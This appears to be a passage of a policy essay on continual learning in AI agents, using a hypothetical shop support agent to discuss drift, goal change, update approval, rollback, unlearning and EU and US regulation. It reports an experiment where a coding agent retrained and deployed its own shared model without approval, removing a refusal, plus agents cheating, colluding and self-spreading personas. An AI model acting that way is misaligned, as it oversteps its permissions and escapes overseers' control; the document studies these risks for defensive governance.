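End states are less of a problem if they recur often enough for testers to find them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for up to 20 turns. Each model's debates tended to end in its own style, and repeated runs ended similarly. Ko and Geiping also recount Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. But when Ko and Geiping had two different models debate, the models drew each other away from their usual end points, some much more strongly than others. The model that plays the customers in a simulation might therefore lead the support agent to an end state that real customers wouldn't.

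Neither Qian nor Ko and Geiping studied learning that outlasts a run. Runs that end in similar places also don't prove that the end state is stable. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) sets four tests and calls a state "attractor-like" only if it passes at least three:

- A predictor can tell with at least 70% accuracy, from the system's state shortly before the end, where it will finish.
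- The system returns to the state, or stays in it, more than chance would explain.
- The pattern still appears when researchers use a different method to represent the text as numbers.
- The system re-enters the state after leaving it, or its paths converge or collapse into it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues hope developers will choose ways of learning that avoid both obstacles, such as update rules that shrink small differences, or limits on how much experience an agent can accumulate before a pause. An agent's instructions may also affect how predictable it is. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), one small model repeatedly processed its own output. The output settled when the model was told to paraphrase the text, but kept moving away when it was told to negate it. Predictable learning can still have bad results, since an agent could predictably settle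 into refunding everyone.

### Whether the proposal answers its critics

One could object that no general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that their proposal would provide those experiments. This is a good reason to run simulations, but it doesn't yet justify relying on a predictor for decisions about release.

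They are more convincing about output filters, which some people think are sufficient. A filter can block an obviously harmful reply, but it may miss a new tendency or catch it too late. Each of the support agent's refunds can look reasonable even as the overall rate climbs. But for a problem as visible and reversible as refunds, a weekly chart of the rate might be almost as useful as a forecast and much easier to produce.

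Another suggestion is to test the agent after every update, as researchers do with simpler learning systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. That seems right when an agent keeps private notes for each of 500 shops, but a supplier that retrains a single shared agent every month can test each version, and should probably do so before paying for a predictor.

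Developers already explore possible behaviour before release by fine-tuning models and trying to provoke them, so the search for reachable behaviour looks like an extension of existing practice. Those pre-release tests ignore what a deployed copy has experienced and what it is likely to meet next, which is mostly a reason to forecast how particular copies will change. Users also already build agents that no developer could test in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that their approach would help there too, but it would also need many more simulations.

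### Three routes to changed goals

A forecast of refund rates leaves open whether the agent's aims might change. The 2026 LessWrong sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents" describes three ways this could happen, in the post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

In the simplest case, the agent's work rewards bad conduct. A company can remove training tasks that encourage dishonesty before release, but after release the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or salespeople who get better at manipulation.

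Researchers have observed such changes in behaviour. Han and colleagues trained a small model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then let it build up a record of easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. Under the experiment's scoring, the loss of accuracy lowered the model's score by more than skipping the tool raised it. The model had therefore carried over a bad habit from the easy problems and was not pursuing a higher reward. Shao and colleagues saw safeguards weaken as agents improved themselves, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects. But none of these changes in behaviour proves that an agent has acquired a lasting new goal.

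The next route is reflection that reorganises an agent's values. Richard Ngo calls this value systematization: the agent comes to see its earlier values as examples of a simpler, broader value. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that only total welfare matters. Suppose the shop tells its agent to follow the refund policy, be honest and treat customers kindly. When these instructions conflict, the agent might decide that all three are ways of keeping customers satisfied. If it saves that conclusion in its notes, it may start to break the policy whenever a refund would please someone.

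According to the post, conflicts like this are likely to trigger reflection, as are unfamiliar situations and changes in how an agent understands the world. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on those values and endorse them. The results could be good, as when people extend moral concern to animals, but they are hard to predict. An agent with memory can also carry its conclusions into later sessions.

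One objection is that an agent can reflect usefully without questioning its basic aims. The support agent can do its job better by asking whether requesting a receipt early prevents arguments, without asking why it should follow the shop's policy at all. The LessWrong post argues that planning already involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals, though it concedes that this habit may not extend to the most basic ones. A later post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, also considers it a serious possibility that good initial training would keep an agent's aims largely intact even if it did reflect on them.

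The sequence's survey of researchers, *Perspectives on continual learning*, found a similar division. Eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this reflection to significantly change the goals of the first such agents to transform the economy. With so few answers, the survey mainly shows that researchers disagree.

So far, only argument and analogy support this route. The sequence proposes testing it by training a model to pursue different goals in different contexts, then giving it a situation where those goals conflict and checking whether its values change as it reflects. Chan asks whether developers could protect a model's core values while letting its beliefs about everyday facts change freely. If they could, the shop's agent could learn a new returns deadline without becoming less honest.

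Goals might also spread through shared memory. If all 500 shops' agents read the same notes, a conclusion one agent saves can influence the others the next day. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that a desire for long-term influence would spread especially well, because an agent with that desire has a reason to pass it on. The routes could combine if one agent picks up a bad tendency at work, turns it into a general principle and saves it where others can read it.

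There is some evidence of spread, but not yet of this kind. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text that would recreate the persona in other chats, but these personas relied on people to spread the text. The colluding agents that Han and colleagues studied influenced one another through a shared record, but they could see from the record that collusion was beneficial, so they may have changed their strategy without changing what they valued.

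### How continual learning could help

The same LessWrong post describes safety benefits. Overseers can read an agent's plain-language memories as well as its actions and its reasoning at the time. If the support agent did decide that customer satisfaction outranks the refund policy, a manager might find the decision in its notes before it affected many refunds.

Reading an agent's notes is not always a reliable way to predict what it will do. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* tested four kinds of self-improving agent with 13 models, changing the experience they received to see whether their decisions changed. The agents consistently relied on raw records of experience, but often ignored or misread condensed versions. A worrying note therefore still needs a deletion test, to see whether the agent behaves differently without it.

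Memory could also improve self-reports. An agent often loses access to its earlier reasoning, so when someone asks why it did something, it may have to guess. A support agent with a detailed record of its past work could explain why it granted a particular refund in March, if it was honest and the record was accurate.

Continual learning could also let developers correct faults sooner. When an agent misjudges a new kind of case, they could retrain it, which might work better than adding another instruction. According to the LessWrong post, however, methods that teach new skills well may not correct an agent's values as well. Better feedback also has limits. Giving the note-writing model the scoring criteria, reports of failed actions and clearer instructions recovered only 31% of the performance that Ye and colleagues' agents had lost on shuffled tasks.

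## Approving, recording and undoing updates

If a test or forecast suggests that the electronics shop's agent is getting worse, someone has to be able to stop the next update or reverse the last one. Both are easier if the supplier releases each update to customers only after someone approves it.

### From proposal to release

For the monthly retraining, the procedure could run like this:

1. The supplier trains a candidate version on a copy of the agent. It writes down what the update should improve and what it should leave alone.
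2. It gives the candidate and the current version the same fixed set of test tickets, including the safety tests.
3. If the candidate passes, it handles 5% of real tickets for a week with its learning switched off.
4. The supplier records what went into the update, what changed and who approved it.
5. If a measure crosses a limit that the supplier set before the trial, software pauses the release and puts the old version back.

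Writing down an update's aim first makes side effects easier to notice. If an update meant to improve charger diagnosis also changes how the agent handles customers' addresses, staff know the second change was unintended.

A week's trial can catch common faults. The shop gets 10,000 tickets a week, so the candidate handles 500. If the current version makes a refund mistake on 5% of tickets and the candidate on 10%, comparing 500 tickets from each will probably show the difference, which is about three standard errors. But a fault that affects one ticket in a thousand has a 61% chance of not appearing in the candidate's 500 tickets.

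Companies already test new versions on some of their users. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes firms that give an updated model to randomly chosen users, sometimes only those who have opted in, and compare the results. Others offer "private previews" to selected organisations, whose specialised needs are hard to reproduce in a test. The supplier could ask a few of its 500 shops to volunteer, but it should include different kinds of shop, because a trial at electronics shops wouldn't show how the update affects the flower shop's agent.

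Notes need a quicker procedure, since the agent may write several a day. A note that one parcel arrived damaged can take effect immediately, but one that affects when the agent pays out money, reveals personal data or skips a check should wait until a manager has read it.

The supplier should set the limits before it sees any results, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards. Testers' doubts can also serve as a trigger, alongside numerical limits. OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. A rule that such doubts delay a release would have given the company time to investigate them.

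Each added trigger makes a false alarm more likely. If the supplier watches 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by accident, a harmless update has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. The supplier should reserve automatic pauses for a few measures of serious harm, such as revealing an address, and have staff look into the rest. The agent shouldn't be able to change the limits or cancel a pause.

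### How far an agent may drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that deployed models should have to stay within some measurable distance of the version that was evaluated. The easiest distance to calculate is the one between the weights:

distance = √( Σ (θ_i − θ_i,released)² )

Measuring how far an update moved the weights takes no test tickets, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. Moving a million weights by 0.001 each gives a distance of 1, and so does moving a single weight by 1, yet the two changes could have completely different effects. Even a large distance can have no effect. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with all their connections, many weights change but every output stays the same.

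An agent's behaviour can also change a great deal when its weights don't change at all. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer malware requests once it read its own notes, even though its weights were the same. The distance between old and new weights therefore shouldn't be used to decide whether an update is safe. It is still worth recording, because a much larger change than usual may mean that something went wrong in training.

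The supplier can measure behaviour more directly by giving both versions the same 1,000 tickets and counting how many decisions differ. Suppose 60 do. Some of those differences are due to chance, so the supplier should also run the released version twice on the same tickets and count how many decisions differ between runs. Staff then read the 60 tickets. If the new version did better on 42 and worse on 18, a limit on total change would mostly count improvements against the update, so it makes more sense to limit how many decisions got worse.

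Each kind of request needs its own limit on the share of decisions an update may change. If 5 of the 1,000 tickets ask for another customer's address, an agent that starts to answer all five has changed only 0.5% of its decisions, which would pass an overall limit of 3%. The supplier should also compare each version with the original tested release, not only with last month's version. If every monthly update changed 2% of decisions, each time on different tickets, every update would pass the 3% limit, but after a year the agent would differ from the original tested release on 24% of tickets.

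The Initiative also proposes separating the stable parts of a system, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Nobody has a dependable way to do this inside a model's weights. It is much easier in the surrounding software, for example by having the order system enforce a maximum refund.

### What to record

The Initiative wants detailed logs of what a model has learned in deployment, so that people can work out later how its behaviour changed. The update equation, (θ_next, s_next) = U(θ, s, e), is a good guide to what the log should contain: the weights and memory before and after, the experience, and the update rule, including any rewards. An invented entry for the support agent might look like this:

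| Item | June update |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point | Weights version 5; notes file of 31 May |
| Experience | 38,400 conversations from May, each with an identifier |
| Update rule | Training on staff verdicts, with 10% old examples mixed in |
| Intended change | Better diagnosis of faulty chargers |
| Measured changes | Correct charger diagnoses up from 71% to 83%; late returns wrongly accepted up from 4% to 6%, against a limit of 8% |
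| Approval | Name of the manager, date, and the tickets covered by the trial |

The Initiative notes that when a learning model causes harm, it can be hard to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both are responsible. If the supplier has saved every version, it can test saved versions on the same ticket to find the first that makes the mistake. By halving the range with each test, it would need at most six tests to search a week of checkpoints, even at Cursor's pace of about 34 a week. The search works if the fault appears reliably and persists in later versions.

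Continuous learning also makes it unclear what counts as a version. The Initiative asks whether a model becomes a new one after a million interactions, or ten million. The support agent's supplier could identify each version by its weights and notes file together, and assign a new version number whenever either changes. Two shops with the same weights but different notes would then have different version numbers.

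Logs put customers' privacy at risk because they contain conversations with names, addresses and complaints. The supplier should restrict who can read the logs and delete them after a set period. Once it deletes them, though, it can no longer rerun an old update leaving out the data that caused trouble.

### Undoing an update

A manager can delete a note, and the supplier can detach an adapter. But if the supplier keeps training the same adapter every month, detaching it removes every month's lessons. To undo only the latest month's training, the supplier needs a copy of the adapter from the month before.

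A lesson stored in the main weights is much harder to remove, and the Initiative notes that nobody can do this reliably. The supplier can either go back to an older checkpoint or try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour without changing the rest.

The older checkpoint is the safer choice because it was saved before the agent learned the bad habit. Keeping old checkpoints rarely takes too much storage. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a week of checkpoints at Cursor's pace would take up 6.8 terabytes. The supplier also has to restore the old notes file, or the restored agent may relearn the habit from notes that the faulty version wrote. A rollback can't recover money the agent has already refunded or take back an address it has already given out.

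Unlearning would let the supplier keep everything else the agent has learned, but the knowledge it removes often comes back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that couldn't be guessed from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

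Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident when companies store a model's weights with less precision, as they often do to make the model cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers reduced each weight to four bits.

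*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous abilities that a leading unlearning method had seemed to remove. If the support agent behaves the same way, an ordinary monthly update could bring back a habit that the supplier thought was gone.

These three studies are two years old, but Anthropic's neuron study of November 2026 also found that most unlearning methods seemed only to hide knowledge. The support agent's case may be somewhat easier, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning holds up better on information learned in fine-tuning than in pre-training. However, they studied facts, not habits such as being too generous with refunds. A supplier that relies on unlearning should retest for the old habit after every later update.

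### When good and bad lessons arrive together

Suppose the June update improved the diagnosis of faulty chargers but also taught the agent to accept nearly all chargers that customers return late. The average for late returns stayed under its limit, so nobody noticed until the end of September. By then the supplier had released three more updates, and going back to the May version would discard all four.

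If h is what the bad lesson costs per week, k is the number of updates the rollback discards and g is what each of them is worth per week, the weekly benefit of rolling back is:

h − k × g

Suppose the agent wrongly accepts 150 returns a week at $60 each, so h is $9,000. Each update prevents 100 other mistakes a week, which cost $10 each to put right, so g is $1,000. Rolling back four updates saves the shop $9,000 − $4,000 = $5,000 a week. If nobody had noticed the fault until the following March, after ten updates, the rollback would have cost $1,000 a week more than the fault. Finding a fault early therefore both limits the harm it does and reduces the cost of rolling back.

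The supplier can recover the good lessons by starting from the May version and repeating the four updates without the material that caused the fault. If that takes three weeks, going without the improvements costs $12,000, compared with $27,000 for leaving the faulty agent in place.

But the agent may have learned both lessons from the same conversations. When a customer returned a faulty charger late, for example, the agent practised diagnosing the fault and also accepted a return after the deadline. Dropping that conversation would lose both examples, so it would be better to keep it and mark the decision about the deadline as wrong. The supplier has to do the same with the conversations behind the July, August and September updates, because the agent may already have been in the habit of accepting late returns during them.

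The supplier can often limit the damage at first without undoing the updates. The shop's order system could refuse any late return that a member of staff hasn't approved. The agent would still tend to accept late returns, but the supplier could keep the good updates in use while it prepares a corrected version.

### When an agent retrains itself

An approval procedure works only if updates go through it. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular reported experiments in which an update did not go through approval. The same model powered a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into a made-up query language and at first got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the system.

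The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model, retrained it without being told to, and put the new version into service for the application and for future copies of itself. In further demonstrations, a model updated this way could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and an update removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service that used the shared model.

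Irregular built this environment, and the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deploying a new model. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. They were also less likely to propose fine-tuning when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. The experiments show that this can happen during routine maintenance, but not how often it happens in companies. They also don't suggest that the agent wanted to change itself, since retraining was one way to do the job it had been given.

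Engineers may train models and release software as part of their normal work, so an agent may have permission to do both even if nobody has decided to let it replace the model. Irregular concludes that organisations need to control whether an agent may change the model and, separately, how they evaluate and approve the result. The support agent's permission to repair the software therefore shouldn't include permission to retrain or release the model. A person should approve the release through an account that no agent can use. A second agent running on the same model would be a poor substitute because it would share the first agent's faults and might itself receive the new weights.

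### The EU AI Act

European law has a rule for systems that keep learning, but it applies only to high-risk ones, such as AI used in recruitment, education or medical devices. An agent that answers questions about refunds for the electronics shop is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks its job applicants would.

A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for. When a system continues to learn, its changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.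 *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

A provider that wants to retrain a recruitment tool every month would therefore benefit from describing the data, the tests and the limits on change from the start. Describing them broadly makes a later update less likely to need a new assessment, but CERRE notes that the system has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The exception suits planned retraining much better than open-ended learning, since a provider can hardly determine in advance what an agent will learn from months of unpredictable work.

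Many cases fall between routine maintenance and substantial modification. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Using the tool on existing employees, with new data and a feature that analyses video, would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications and its accuracy shifts between demographic groups, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. CERRE wants the Commission's guidelines, which were still in preparation in June 2026, to include criteria and worked examples. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to CERRE's series, though the views are the author's own.

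Another of its examples shows how a planned update to one system can cause harm through another. A hospital uses one system to estimate how risky an operation is, and a second to monitor patients afterwards, with alarms set according to the first system's score. The first system's provider retrains it within the approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. Neither system, taken on its own, has been substantially modified. A supplier's fixed tests should therefore also cover the systems that use the agent's output.

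It can also be unclear who is responsible for a change. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This rule is workable when the customer decides to make the change. CERRE doubts that the similar rule for general-purpose systems fits an agent that drifts into high-risk work without anyone choosing to use it that way. A similar question arises when an agent rewrites its own notes at the customer's premises.

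*Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the recruitment tool rarely shortlists older applicants, few of them get hired. The next round of training data then contains few older employees who did well, and the tool becomes even less likely to shortlist older applicants. The provider could break the loop by having people assess a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a section on systems that continue to learn.

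None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The text from the Council of the EU (2026) amends a different paragraph of Article 43 and leaves the exception for learning systems unchanged. It also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after release.

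### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience approving changes in advance. A company that applies to sell a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

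Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a company's plan for updates should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, including the performance the new version has to reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another. A plan can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals.

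One example is Caption Guidance, software that shows the person performing a heart ultrasound how to move the probe to get a good image. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted its use of a change control plan in the agency's 2021 action plan for medical AI. Such a plan might allow a company to retrain its software on scans from more hospitals, provided the new version passes the agreed tests, but it wouldn't allow the company to turn a guidance tool into one that diagnoses heart disease.

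The electronics shop's supplier could follow a similar procedure, with a regulator approving it before the first update. The procedure has the same limitation as the European exception. A company can write a plan for the improvements it expects, but updates can also have side effects that nobody planned. Shao and colleagues, for example, found that an agent could become less safe as it got better at its work. The tests in the plan have to check for such side effects too.

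### Rules for general-purpose models

Rules for the models underneath most agents are less precise about later changes. These models have no approved purpose to serve as a baseline, as CERRE points out about general-purpose systems in Europe, so it is harder to say when a change has gone too far.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most powerful models commit to updating their safety report if something seriously undermines its conclusions. Further training or access to new tools can do this. They also commit to updating the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. That schedule would be slow for an agent that changes several times a day, unless the company recognises which update undermines the report.

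Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is about as poor a guide to changes in behaviour as the distance between the old and new weights. Jan Betley and colleagues used 6,000 training examples to make GPT-4o misaligned on subjects unrelated to those examples, which would have taken far less than a third of the original computing power.

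In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The article treats the result as licensing in practice.

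Such a framework works best for a model with a release date. At Cursor's pace, a company would produce 144 new checkpoints during a 30-day review of the first. If the framework covers only major new models, most of what an agent learns will go unreviewed, but requiring a review of every update would make continual learning impossible for the models it covers. The government could choose a rule in between, such as a limit on drift, but The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

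### Whether rules aimed at models miss these changes

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the difficulty is more general. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, they argue that current policy centres on testing a model before release, on the assumption that its training largely determines what it can do. That assumption weakens as more progress comes from elsewhere. They describe three sources of such "non-model gains":

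- A model can do better if it spends more computing power on each question. With one such technique, a model with four billion weights matched larger reasoning models.
- Software and tools around a model can extend what it does. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- Someone may combine a model with restricted assets that its developer never had, such as classified data.

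They list continual learning among the gains that may matter later, because they associate it mainly with changes to the weights. They warn that a safe model could start to behave unsafely if malicious users poison its training or if it accidentally loses its safety training, and they suggest monitoring after release.

This seems to underrate the problem in one respect, since agents with fixed weights already learn through their notes. Notes made Tablan and colleagues' banking agent more successful, and made one of the agents Liang and colleagues tested much more likely to cheat. A test of the model alone would have missed both changes. The argument is weaker for shared weights, because a regulator can treat an updated checkpoint as a new version of a model it already oversees. The main difficulty there is deciding which checkpoints to examine.

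One objection is that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it. Many of the most striking results, including Big Sleep, used leading models. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the best results still require a leading model. They want to add to model rules, not replace them. Another answer applies to learning agents, which can do harm because their tendencies have changed, even if they haven't become more capable. The support agent, for example, was always able to refund a charger that a customer returned late.

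The more serious objection is that the alternatives to model testing may be premature or unworkable. Too many products are built on language models for a regulator to examine each one, and monitoring in the cloud raises privacy problems. Rules for whole companies could lead to superficial compliance, or favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. Goemans and colleagues concede most of this, but they think governments should work on alternatives before model testing has visibly failed.

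Rules for companies are probably the best fit for continual learning among their suggestions. A regulator couldn't approve the private notes of 500 shops, but it could check whether the supplier tests its updates, keeps usable logs and can reverse a change. The FDA already does something similar when it approves the method for an update before the update exists. Company rules wouldn't reach people who download an open model and let it learn on their own computers.

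The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would go further and give regulators a live view of how deployed models behave. That might be justified for a few systems that could cause great harm, but it would be intrusive and expensive for a shop's support agent. The initiative also suggests that evaluations should state how long they remain valid, which would be easier to adopt. The supplier could list the weights and notes covered on each test report, and have the approval lapse after a month, or sooner if the agent exceeds one of its drift limits.
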